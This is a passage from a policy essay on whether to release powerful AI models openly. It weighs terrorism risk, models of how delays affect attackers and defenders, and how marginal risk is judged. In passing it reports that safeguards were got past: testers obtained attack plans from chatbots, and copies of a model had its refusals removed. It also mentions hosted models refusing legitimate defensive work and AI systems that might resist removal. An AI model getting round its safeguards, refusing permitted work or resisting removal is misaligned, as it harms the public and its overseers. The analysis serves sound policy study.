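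Bostrom also says that vulnerabilities can open and close. One closes when protection becomes affordable or when people lose the ability to cause the harm. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently, and the protection date never arrives. He considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Whether AI spreads too gradually to fit

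One reply to Bostrom is that AI's abilities improve at different rates in different fields, and people need time and equipment to turn them into harm, so AI is not a single invention that suddenly makes mass destruction easy. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that extremists will exploit AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy West Point, says that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical. Terrorists have historically preferred tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt.

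Recent evidence from Nigeria partly supports this picture. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) draws on interviews with former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram, who said they had begun using AI years ago. The group has worked AI into its combat and daily operations. That is serious, but it resembles the steady adoption CSIS expects more than the arrival of easy nuclear weapons.

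The reply is persuasive against the idea that AI as a whole is a black ball. It is less persuasive about particular capabilities, because Bostrom's hypothesis requires only one that is destructive and accessible enough. Gradual progress can also make a specific ability available quite suddenly. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 could sometimes take full control of a program, which its predecessor from about two months earlier never did.

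Terrorists prefer cheap, simple tools, but that is less reassuring as AI gets cheaper and simpler. Kembery cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls roughly a thousandfold in five years.

Bostrom's scheme also includes gradual harm, in a world where many people have reason to do something slightly damaging and the combined effect is devastating. His example is a much worse version of global warming. Developers who each publish a model with a small marginal risk could be in a similar position, although nobody has shown that the combined effect would come close to his definition of devastation.

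### The Belfer Center's predictions

A disaster much smaller than Bostrom's would still change the debate about open models. In October 2026, Stephen Casper, Juelich and others published the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a failure has already happened and work backwards to its causes. The paper examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to an attack, and sketches two scenarios. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack might occur.

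"Major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Casper told Pazzanese that some AI laws use the same thresholds to define a critical incident or risk. He also expects the attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

This prediction is harder to falsify than it looks, because after a successful attack with a closed model, almost anyone would call its safeguards poor. Juelich cites an 18 November report by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. The office's investigators got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce viable plans for terrorist attacks. If that makes all four poorly safeguarded, the prediction rules out very little. A fairer test would define adequate safeguards before an attack, for example by how long skilled testers need to get past them.

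The first major case could also be a conventional attack. The Belfer Center's predictions cover only cyber, biological and chemical attacks, so they would exclude a bombing planned with a chatbot even if it killed more than 50 people. The plans that the government investigators obtained included mass-casualty bombings. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to treat conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

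Even an attack that met the Belfer Center's definition wouldn't prove that the hazard was permanently beyond control, because it might exploit a flaw that engineers then repaired within days. A method that kept working after it became widely known would be a worse sign.

### Why people may notice too late

Outsiders can take years to learn that a harmful group has a capability. Juelich conducted her interviews in 2025 and 2026, long after Boko Haram's members say they began using AI. A group that runs a downloaded model privately may leave even less evidence. Governments could therefore believe they are still in the adaptation buffer after the access date has passed.

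The protection date is just as hard to observe, because defenders can test only for the failures they think of. Bostrom describes Castle Bravo, a 1954 American nuclear test. The bomb's designers calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15. They had assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction, and their margin of error did not allow for that assumption being wrong.

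*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) identifies the same weakness in forecasts of AI catastrophes. Analysts can't assign a probability to an event that nobody has imagined, and they tend to infer future dangers only from past ones. The paper proposes generating and refining catastrophic scenarios systematically. This could reveal some neglected dangers, though a vivid scenario is not evidence that an event is likely.

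People could easily mistake a few years without a catastrophe for evidence of adequate protection. If an unprotected capability had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would still be about a 59 per cent chance of five years passing without one.

The opposite mistake is to treat every warning as proof that the threshold is near. According to *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026), Axios reported in October 2026 that AI companies were rehearsing for a major disaster, most likely a cyberattack, which they expected within 6 to 12 months. Lawson objects that cybersecurity experts have relied on the same failed script for thirty years, and that journalists treat the rehearsals as evidence of danger. He is right that rehearsing for a disaster doesn't show how likely it is. The forecast does have a deadline, and it will have failed if no such attack occurs by October 2027.

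## Does delaying release buy safety, and for whom?

Delaying a model's release improves safety if it holds attackers back for longer than defenders, and if defenders use the time to fix weaknesses. Delay works best against people with little skill or money, who have no other way to get the capability, and worst against states and well-funded criminal groups, which can steal or copy the model, or build a substitute. Nobody has measured how long a delay would hold back any of these groups, so formal arguments for or against it rest largely on assumed numbers.

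### The case for lasting restriction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states. It bases this plan on existing controls over nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

One part of the plan is to track every advanced chip. Sellers would need a licence naming the buyer, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. Chips could also have built-in software that estimates their location from signal delays and disables them in the wrong country.

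The plan would also protect the weights of the most advanced models against terrorists and disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues don't think companies can realistically keep out the most capable states. Trying would take years and drive away foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies. They consider publishing the weights potentially far more dangerous than theft by a rival state, because terrorists are much more likely than a rival state to build a biological weapon. So they suggest an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

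Finally, developers would add safeguards to the models they host and check the identity of customers who want sensitive help. A verified virologist could get answers that an anonymous account couldn't. Developers would be presumed partly responsible if someone used their model to cause great harm, which would give them a reason to keep improving the safeguards.

The plan is most convincing for biology, where defences may take years to build and the proposed ban would cover few models. The chip controls are less convincing against misuse, since anyone can rent the few chips needed to run GLM-5.3.

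### Toner's alternative

Toner replies that indefinite restriction would become more invasive and less effective every year, because keeping a particular skill from terrorists means restricting a fixed level of capability, which takes less computing power to reach over time. She says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

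The two sides are closer than they sound. Hendrycks and colleagues call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" and want governments to use the time it provides to protect infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Toner supports some restriction. She suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation want a delay of only a year or two and worry at least as much about AI takeover as about terrorism. She thinks they talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable, and they end up seeming to defend permanent surveillance.

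She proposes making the most of the adaptation buffer instead. Governments could use it to teach infrastructure operators what attacks to expect. They could also pay companies to build security tools on the best models, so that these tools are widely used before attackers have similar models.

Toner gives two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide availability, and researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities so that defenders start sooner.

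Some forecasts have been fairly accurate. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60 per cent to 87 per cent by early 2026, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The leading models scored around 80 per cent at the start of 2026, and Mythos Preview later scored 93. But defenders need to know when a model will be able to build a working attack without help, and they can't learn that from a programming score. The forecast might still have been enough reason to start repairing old software in 2025.

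Toner admits that her strategy could fail if AI advances very quickly. Several new kinds of misuse might arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption, international conflict and possibly a loss of control over AI systems. In that case, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." A short restriction is probably worth more if AI advances quickly, because each extra month is a larger part of the time available. But defenders would also be less likely to finish any large project in that time.

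### Where to stop the harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) offers a way to decide how defenders should use the time gained by delaying release. It follows a capability from development and spread to use, initial harm and wider damage. Restriction acts on development and spread, while adaptation takes the spread as given and tries to avoid harmful use, defend against the initial harm or remedy the wider damage.

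Suppose criminals use AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal designs. The company might avoid the attack by making employees' names and contact details harder to find. It could defend itself by training staff and requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files. It could also limit the damage from a successful theft by keeping some false designs on its servers.

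Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to larger threats, including a gradual loss of control in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI.

| Aim | Cyberattack on critical infrastructure | Loss of control to AI decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the harmful use | International cooperation to trace and prosecute attackers | Limits on automated decisions in high-stakes roles |
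| Defend against the initial harm | AI tools that find and patch flaws; shared information about attacks | Human approval of important decisions; audits; protection for whistleblowers |
| Remedy the damage | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the grid; compensation | Removing harmful AI systems from their roles; shared incident reports |

They offer these as examples and don't claim that each would work. The measures against loss of control mostly assume that people can still overrule the system. These measures might prevent institutions from drifting into dependence on AI, but would be much less useful against a system that resisted removal.

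For each new danger, society would have to assess the risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure the result. This can be very slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that effective measures against smoking came decades after the harm was widely understood. They recommend staged release partly because it gives society more time.

Bengio and colleagues call current efforts to build resilience against AI "uneven and largely untested". Özcan and colleagues think there is still a short time to prepare for more capable open models while the threats remain fairly limited. They want preparation to reinforce the governance of AI, not replace it.

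The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes resilience part of the release decision, so the same model could be acceptable to publish in a well-prepared society but not in a poorly prepared one. That is sensible in principle, but a developer can't publish weights only where people are prepared. Once the weights are online, hospitals with old computers are exposed to the same model as banks with large security teams.

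Preparedness is also difficult to measure. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) describes a tension between coping, which preserves an existing system, and adaptation, which may require changing it. A water company with good backups can cope with an attack, but it might have to replace its control system to stop the next one.

### Who gets delayed

Delaying release affects defenders who lack access as well as attackers, though arguments for delay usually focus on attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models three groups: sophisticated attackers such as states and organised criminals, a large and scattered population of defenders, and opportunists who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get.

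If a developer withholds its model, sophisticated attackers find an adequate substitute at a rate λ_S and defenders at a rate λ_D. Commey's illustrative values are λ_S = 0.95 and λ_D = 0.70 a year, which correspond to average waits of about 13 and 17 months. If the rate λ is constant, the probability of having found no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*).

Release gives everyone the capability at once. If the capability is worth *q* to a group, release therefore adds an expected amount at time *t* of:

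*q* × e^(−λ*t*)

| Time after release | Added for sophisticated attackers | Added for defenders | Added for opportunists with no substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.62*q* | 0.70*q* | Nearly *q* |
| 1 year | 0.39*q* | 0.50*q* | Nearly *q* |
| 3 years | 0.06*q* | 0.12*q* | Nearly *q* |

In this example, release helps opportunists most, and it helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers because the attackers were more likely to get the capability anyway. The last column is least believable at three years, since falling costs would probably give opportunists a substitute too.

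The comparison also assumes that the capability is equally useful to everyone. In the fuller version of his model, Commey sets its direct usefulness at 1.10 for sophisticated attackers and 0.95 for defenders. At those values, release helps the attackers more for about the first seven months and the defenders more after that. The seven-month estimate excludes the benefit of having many defenders working on different programs, which he counts separately.

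The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster. In Commey's example with λ_S = 0.2 and λ_D = 1.5, release adds about 3.7 times as much to attackers as to defenders after a year. Commey uses a single rate for all defenders, but their access to substitutes varies. A large bank can probably buy a good security model more easily than most criminals can, while a volunteer who maintains a small open-source program may find it harder to get one than a criminal with stolen account details.

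### The chance that selected defenders act in time

A developer can also give selected defenders access to a model before publishing it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations such a head start. Commey calculates the chance that defenders with early access have protection in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute for the model.

Suppose selected defenders deploy protection at a rate μ a year, and the developer publishes the model after τ years. The probability that a defender finishes at around time *t* is proportional to μe^(−μ*t*). The probability that attackers still lack a substitute at that time is e^(−λ_S*t*). Multiplying the two and adding up every possible time from 0 to τ gives:

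∫₀^τ μe^(−(μ+λ_S)*t*) d*t* = μ/(μ+λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ_S)τ))

This matches Proposition 5 in Commey's paper. The fraction μ/(μ+λ_S) is the defenders' chance of winning a race with no deadline. Release day sets a deadline, so the expression in brackets reduces that chance. If defenders take six months on average (μ = 2) and the window lasts six months, their chance of winning is 0.678 × 0.771, or about 52 per cent.

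| Case | Chance that defenders act in time |
|---|---|
| μ = 2, λ_S = 0.95, six-month window | 52% |
| Same, with a twelve-month window | 64% |
| Same, with no deadline | 68% |
| Six-month window, defenders twice as fast (μ = 4) | 74% |
| Six-month window, attackers' average wait cut to five months (λ_S = 2.4) | 40% |

Doubling defenders' speed helps more than extending the window indefinitely. With Commey's baseline of μ = 2.5, the six-month window succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. In another of his cases, defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months, and a one-year window has only an 11 per cent chance of success.

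There is a little evidence on how quickly defenders move. Aspen Digital reports that by 22 May 2026 Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and that they had patched 75. Several maintainers asked the company to slow down because they couldn't design repairs fast enough. If Anthropic had reported all 530 on the day it announced Glasswing, μ would be about 1.2. It presumably reported many later, so the maintainers were probably faster than that.

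Even so, Just Security reports that for years patches have been installed weeks to months after their release, so μ is lower for protection in use than for patches.

### When release overtakes control

Commey then asks how quickly attackers must find substitutes for publishing an AI model to be better than keeping control of it. He uses a simplified version of the mathematical model in which harm rises in proportion to attackers' capability. He discounts later harm at a rate ρ of 0.35 a year.

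Under restriction, sophisticated attackers still do some of the harm they would have done with immediate access. The share is:

*F* = λ_S ÷ (λ_S + ρ)

With λ_S = 0.95, *F* is 0.73. Restriction therefore prevents only about 27 per cent of the discounted harm from these attackers.

To find the threshold, imagine first that sophisticated attackers could never find a substitute. Release would then have some net cost, after adding up all the harm and subtracting the benefits to defenders and ordinary users. Divide that cost by the total harm these attackers would do with immediate access, and call the result θ. Release is better than control when *F* is greater than θ, which happens when λ_S rises above:

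ρ × θ ÷ (1 − θ)

Release becomes better once attackers' average wait falls below about 23 months if θ is 0.6, or about 4 months if θ is 0.9. People who agree about how fast attackers find substitutes could still disagree about release, because θ depends on how they value everything else.

θ works as a threshold only when it is between 0 and 1. If opportunists or permanent losses did enough damage, θ could be 1 or more, and control would be better however fast attackers are. If θ is zero or less, the benefits of release justify it even when sophisticated attackers have no other route.

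### Why each policy wins somewhere

In a fuller version of the model, Commey compares four policies and assumes that large gaps between attackers and defenders cause disproportionate damage. He runs the comparison first with one set of baseline values, then with 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs.

| Policy | Welfare at baseline (higher is better) | Share of combinations in which it is best | Conditions that favour it |
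|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | Severe opportunistic misuse and slow substitution by attackers |
| Defenders first, then public release | −1.067 | 31.3% | Fairly high misuse, but valuable protection from eventual wide access |
| Immediate open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | Moderate misuse and productive defenders |
| Immediate open weights with few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | Very little misuse, so safeguards mostly get in the way |

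The winning window at baseline lasts 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, and he warns against treating its length as a recommendation. The percentages depend on the ranges he chose for the inputs and aren't probabilities. Controlled access is best in 7.7 per cent of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3 per cent with wider ones.

The results are more useful for showing which inputs matter. Controlled access's share of wins falls from 25.3 per cent in the slowest quarter of the range for attackers' substitution to 12.9 per cent in the fastest. Its share rises from 2.5 per cent in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse to 38.2 per cent in the highest. The result therefore depends more on how much harm unskilled people would do with an easily available model than on how quickly attackers find substitutes.

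Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove a model's safeguards, but that at baseline the safeguards still deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse. This seems optimistic for a popular open model, given how quickly copies of GLM-5.3 that had refusals removed appeared. If safeguards deter less than about 42 per cent of opportunistic misuse, and Commey's other baseline numbers stay the same, controlled access becomes better than immediate release with safeguards.

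He also assumes at first that everyone can use a published model the day it comes out. In another test, he adds separate delays for attackers and defenders. Immediate release with safeguards then beats a defender-first window only if defenders start using the model sooner than sophisticated attackers do. The slow patching in 2026 is a reason to doubt that they would.

### Testing the assumptions

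Commey assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. But one release can supply both groups, as the publication of GLM-5.3 did. Shared releases make controlled access look somewhat better, because attackers spend less time with a capability that defenders lack. If defenders at baseline got all their substitutes from releases that also reached attackers on the same day, the welfare of controlled access would rise from −1.459 to about −1.35, but its rank wouldn't change.

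The assumption of constant rates matters more for short windows. Under this assumption, attackers who don't yet have a substitute are as likely to find one in the first month as in any later month. Open models, however, have tended to arrive after a lag of several months. If attackers always waited exactly five months, a six-month window with μ = 2 would succeed about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent if they found substitutes at a constant rate with an average wait of five months. A steady lag would therefore make early access for defenders more useful than Commey's formula suggests.

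Substitutes should become easier to find as costs fall. Toner argues that a restriction that worked well in its first year could be nearly useless in its fourth.

The most important input may be the figure for catastrophic losses that persist because nobody can recall the weights, which the analyst has to supply. Commey sets it at 0.38 for safeguarded open weights. Raising it to about 0.73, with everything else unchanged, would make immediate release with safeguards worse than controlled access. Someone who thinks a published model could help cause a pandemic would enter a much larger figure, and the model's equations can't be used to determine how likely that is.

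Commey's high discount rate, which he keeps fixed in all his tests, also calls for caution. Harm ten years away counts for only about 3 per cent as much as the same harm today. A lower rate wouldn't necessarily favour restriction, since a delay of about a year would then avert a smaller share of the total harm. At 5 per cent a year, sophisticated attackers would still do about 95 per cent of the discounted harm despite the restriction.

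The model is about people who misuse AI, so it has little bearing on loss of control. A developer that delays publication might use the time to find and fix a fault in the AI system. That benefit doesn't depend on whether attackers or defenders find substitutes sooner.

### Do serious attackers already have substitutes?

If a state already has an equally good model, withholding another one doesn't take away that state's capability and may only deprive defenders of it. Several security writers thought this was roughly the situation in mid-2026.

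On 12 June the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after reports of a way around their safeguards. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Lawfare reports that officials also held up a public release by OpenAI. While the restrictions were in force, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was free to download.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took a warning that month from the cybersecurity agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand to mean they believed powerful hacking skills could no longer be limited to people with good intentions. That was probably true of many skills, but his title overstated the evidence, because GLM-5.2 wasn't yet an adequate substitute for the ability Anthropic was restricting.

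The security writer Joshua Saxe points out in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals who use a hosted model risk exposing their methods and targets in the developer's records, a risk they avoid by running GLM-5.2 privately. A downloaded model may therefore be more useful to a criminal than an equally capable hosted one. Commey leaves out this difference and treats an attacker as either having an adequate substitute or not.

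Saxe concludes that defenders should get the best hosted models quickly, even if attackers sometimes get access too. Aspen Digital wants the US government to supply defenders with AI tools, but stresses that defenders also need people who can check the results. Otherwise a small company might receive reports of thousands of possible flaws and be unable to tell which were real.

Their arguments against restricting a monitored service are stronger than their arguments for publishing weights. A developer can give many defenders access to a hosted model without giving up control of it. Hosted access won't help in every emergency, as Hugging Face found. Commey reports that Hugging Face afterwards recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model on the defender's own machines for work the hosted models refuse. The vetted model could be a private copy, so a government could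 arrange this without making the strongest models public.

### What nobody has measured

Commey names six quantities that a proper release decision would need but no one has measured. For some of them, there is evidence about something similar.

| Unmeasured quantity | Nearest evidence so far |
|---|---|
| How long sophisticated attackers take to find an adequate substitute | The lag between releases of closed and open models, which doesn't show when attackers could use them |
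| How long defenders take to find one they can legally use, and at what cost | Individual cases such as Hugging Face |
| How long defenders take to turn access into working protection | Counts of patches from Glasswing |
| How many people would do harm only if a model were public, and how much | Counts of models without refusals, which don't show who uses them or why |
| How much extra protection comes from wider participation, and how cheaply each side can use the capability | No direct measurement |
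| How often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work, and how long permission takes | The refusals in the Hugging Face investigation |

A company running an early-access programme could fairly easily record when each member received the model, found a flaw, repaired it and installed the repair. It could also count the legitimate requests its filters refused. The number of people whom public release would turn into attackers is much harder to measure, and Commey's results depend heavily on it.

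### The older problem of software flaws

Security researchers have faced a similar question about timing for decades. When they find a flaw in software, they usually tell its maker privately and give it time to write a patch before telling the public. A short delay may leave too little time for a good patch, but a long one may let a criminal find the same flaw and use it while customers are unaware of it.

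Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, study how long this protected period should be. They point out that the policy affects how quickly the company produces a patch and how good the patch is. Commey's model omits this effect because μ does not depend on the length of the window. If a distant release date made selected defenders work less urgently, a longer window would improve safety less than his formula predicts. Very short deadlines could also lead to bad patches.

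Once a flaw is public, attackers are often much faster than defenders. Aspen Digital cites an average of less than a day between disclosure and the first attack, and a median of 43 days to fully resolve flaws on the US government's list of known exploited flaws. If both sides worked at constant rates matching these figures, a defender would finish first only about 2 per cent of the time. This exaggerates the danger from an ordinary flaw, because many are never attacked, but it shows why companies want to repair important programs before their flaws are made public.

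Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warn in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* against applying the lessons of software disclosure directly to AI. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because attackers might well have found it anyway and programmers can usually write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically.

Many harms from AI have no comparable patch. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals using an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that habit. A company can require staff to confirm payments in another way, but every company has to adopt the rule separately. Physical locks have a similar problem. In 2003 a researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only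 complete remedy was to replace the master-key system.

Hacking is closer to the software case, because people can at least patch the flaws that a model finds. But a model can find many flaws, and nobody can list them all in advance, so there is no date by which defenders will have patched everything. For a pathogen without a vaccine, early access might help researchers start work but wouldn't by itself protect anyone.

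AI developers argued over whether to delay the release of GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI released it in stages because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews and news. The largest version came out 264 days after the announcement, according to Commey. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced the model and published their version to show that holding it back was futile. One of them compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the delay of about one month that is common before software flaws are disclosed.

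The students showed that capable outsiders could copy GPT-2, but that doesn't mean everyone could. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to most help people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use what a developer publishes but not to produce it themselves. For model weights, this includes people who can run a model but can't afford to train one. Commey's opportunists are in this group. Critics of delay overlook them when pointing out that a hostile state could build its own model.

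Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common argument for publishing that somebody else soon will. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Commey, by contrast, counts rivals' releases among the substitutes available to attackers. His approach is reasonable for a developer that can't influence its rivals and wants to know what its own restriction would achieve. But if five developers all reason this way, each can correctly conclude that withholding its own model would delay attackers very little, even though withholding all five might delay them for months.

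## Does early spread make later governance harder?

Early spread makes later governance harder, mainly because nobody can withdraw a published model and because businesses that rely on open models resist new limits. But early releases also give researchers and governments evidence they would otherwise lack, and governments can still influence who hosts models and what developers publish next. The US government began a voluntary review of powerful models in 2026, but it reportedly excludes open-weight models.

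### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, thought people rarely know about a technology's harmful effects while they are still able to change the technology. Early in a technology's life, he wrote in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, and by the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*).

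Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they couldn't foresee air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Today the harms are obvious, but changing cars means also changing the many things that depend on them.

Collingridge recommended decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo easily, since he didn't expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma of control. By that standard, publishing a model's weights is a bad decision, because nobody can undo it. But in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling point to other remedies he proposed, including keeping several technical options available. Open models help with that, because users can switch between them.

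Croy objects that keeping a decision easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend without some idea of how bad the mistakes might be. He thinks people usually have partial knowledge, which improves over time.

In February 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues judged in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. They assumed that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically as models improved. Two years later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The earlier judgement may still have been right for the models of its time.

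AI also differs from the car because developers decide whether to publish each new model. Publishing a weak model in 2024 didn't oblige anyone to publish a strong one in 2026. Early spread could still have weakened control by increasing the number of people to police, giving businesses a stake in open models, encouraging releases from abroad, and raising the level of risk considered acceptable.

### From a few developers to many users

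A government that wants to limit a closed model can deal with one company, but once the weights are public, it may have to deal with anyone who runs, alters or reposts the model.

Image generators show how early spread can make later governance harder. Kapoor and colleagues found that open models had made it much easier for people without technical skill to create sexual images of real people without their consent. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so preventing their spread generally isn't feasible. Safeguards in newer models also won't stop people from using old ones. Authorities can still act against models tailored for this purpose and against people who share the images. The non-profit Stop NCII coordinates the removal of known images from online platforms. But this work is slow and often starts after someone has been hurt.

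The largest language models are easier to police because most users have to rent the hardware or pay a company that hosts the model. Even in compressed form, Thinking Machines' Inkling needs four of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight H200s (*Inkling Model Card*, 2026). Companies that specialise in hosting models know which ones they run, so a government could enforce rules through these companies. This approach becomes less useful as smaller models catch up in capability.

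MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that governments should ban open models that fail safety tests, even if some people would still get them. He compares this to gun control, which he says has improved public safety although some criminals still have guns. A ban would probably deter many opportunists and nearly all legitimate companies. But seizing copies of a model would be less effective than seizing guns, because a single remaining copy can supply any number of people.

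### Businesses that depend on open models

MacCarthy reports that many American startups and larger companies use Chinese open models. When some US officials suggested restricting those models in 2026, Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association campaigned against it. MacCarthy thinks their campaign partly explains why the government left open models out of its safety review. Lawfare reports that more than 230 other companies and organisations joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta in a letter opposing broad restrictions.

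AI developers depend on open models too. Thinking Machines trained Inkling from scratch but used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) observed that when companies publish models, their software often becomes an industry standard, as was happening with Meta's Llama.

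This dependence is different from society's dependence on cars. A company that has downloaded a model can keep its product running even if the government restricts future releases, though it would lose access to better free models and might have to pay more for closed ones. The obstacle to new rules is therefore mostly political.

Opposition from businesses doesn't necessarily mean that governance has failed. An article in Just Security points out that most governments, universities and startups will never be able to build a leading model themselves, and many can't afford to rely entirely on closed ones, so they would lose something valuable if open models were restricted. It is hard to tell from the lobbying alone how much of it protects public benefits and how much protects profits.

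### Releases from abroad

National rules differ widely. When Özcan and colleagues compared them in July 2025, the European Union had a voluntary code advising developers of open and closed models to adopt safety measures before release. China's rules for generative AI focused on content, intellectual property and users' rights. Neither the US nor the UK had binding rules specifically for advanced open models.

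One company can publish a model similar to one that another company considers too dangerous to publish. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated open model R1 outperformed Opus 4 on a combined set of general tests. Those tests didn't measure the same abilities as Anthropic's tests, so R1 may have been less dangerous than its scores suggest.

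The article in Just Security argues that ending open development in the US probably wouldn't slow China down and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. That is plausible, but it is mainly an argument against the US acting alone. MacCarthy wants to require all developers to pass safety reviews for access to the American market, which would give China a reason to cooperate. The requirement might influence companies that sell hosted services in the US more than those that only give their weights away.

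Early releases by American companies probably helped foreign rivals learn, but foreign releases would be a problem anyway, because Chinese companies can train strong models and decide for themselves whether to publish them.

### Marginal risk and its rising baseline

Developers often decide whether to publish a model by estimating its marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for doing this:

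1. Identify the threat, including who might carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The method prevents some obvious mistakes, such as treating a model as a serious new danger because it repeats alarming biological facts from Wikipedia. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse, six had left out or only partly completed at least one of its steps. They acknowledge that the method doesn't weigh risks against benefits or account for unforeseen dangers, so it isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release a model.

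Inkling shows both the appeal and the weakness of this approach. Thinking Machines published the model on 15 July 2026, after concluding that it posed no risk of "material uplift beyond what’s already available in the open-weight ecosystem". The comparison seems fair, because on every general test for which the model card gives scores for other open models, at least one of them beat Inkling. GLM-5.2, published a month earlier, scored 82.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, compared with Inkling's 63.8 per cent.

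Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising it, could make harmful abilities easier to use. The company says it is "important but not sufficient" to show that a model isn't the most dangerous one available. The audio comparison is the least complete, because the card lists no scores for other open models on its three audio tests.

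Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 had made Inkling easier to justify. If every developer compares its model with the latest ones, the accepted level of risk can keep rising. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose each release may be up to 5 per cent riskier than the riskiest existing model, and each developer goes up to the limit. After 20 releases, the risk would be more than two and a half times what it was at the start. A fixed limit of 20 per cent above the starting level would stop the fourth release.

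A group of models can also approach a dangerous level without any standing out, so comparing them only with one another can hide the danger. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss. On a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and two Chinese open models did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

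*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes basing decisions about open releases on comparisons with earlier open releases. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers don't consistently say whether they compare a model with other current models or with a world before modern AI, and recommends that they do so.

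A fixed standard has disadvantages too. The Frontier Model Forum warns that it could handicap a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Withholding Inkling wouldn't have removed the copies of GLM-5.2 that people had already downloaded. But comparisons with competitors can mislead a developer even when the models are equally capable. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* notes that some companies' policies let them weaken their safeguards if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, so a second careless company can add harm even if its model has no new abilities. One company's decision could also lead several others to weaken their safeguards at the same time.

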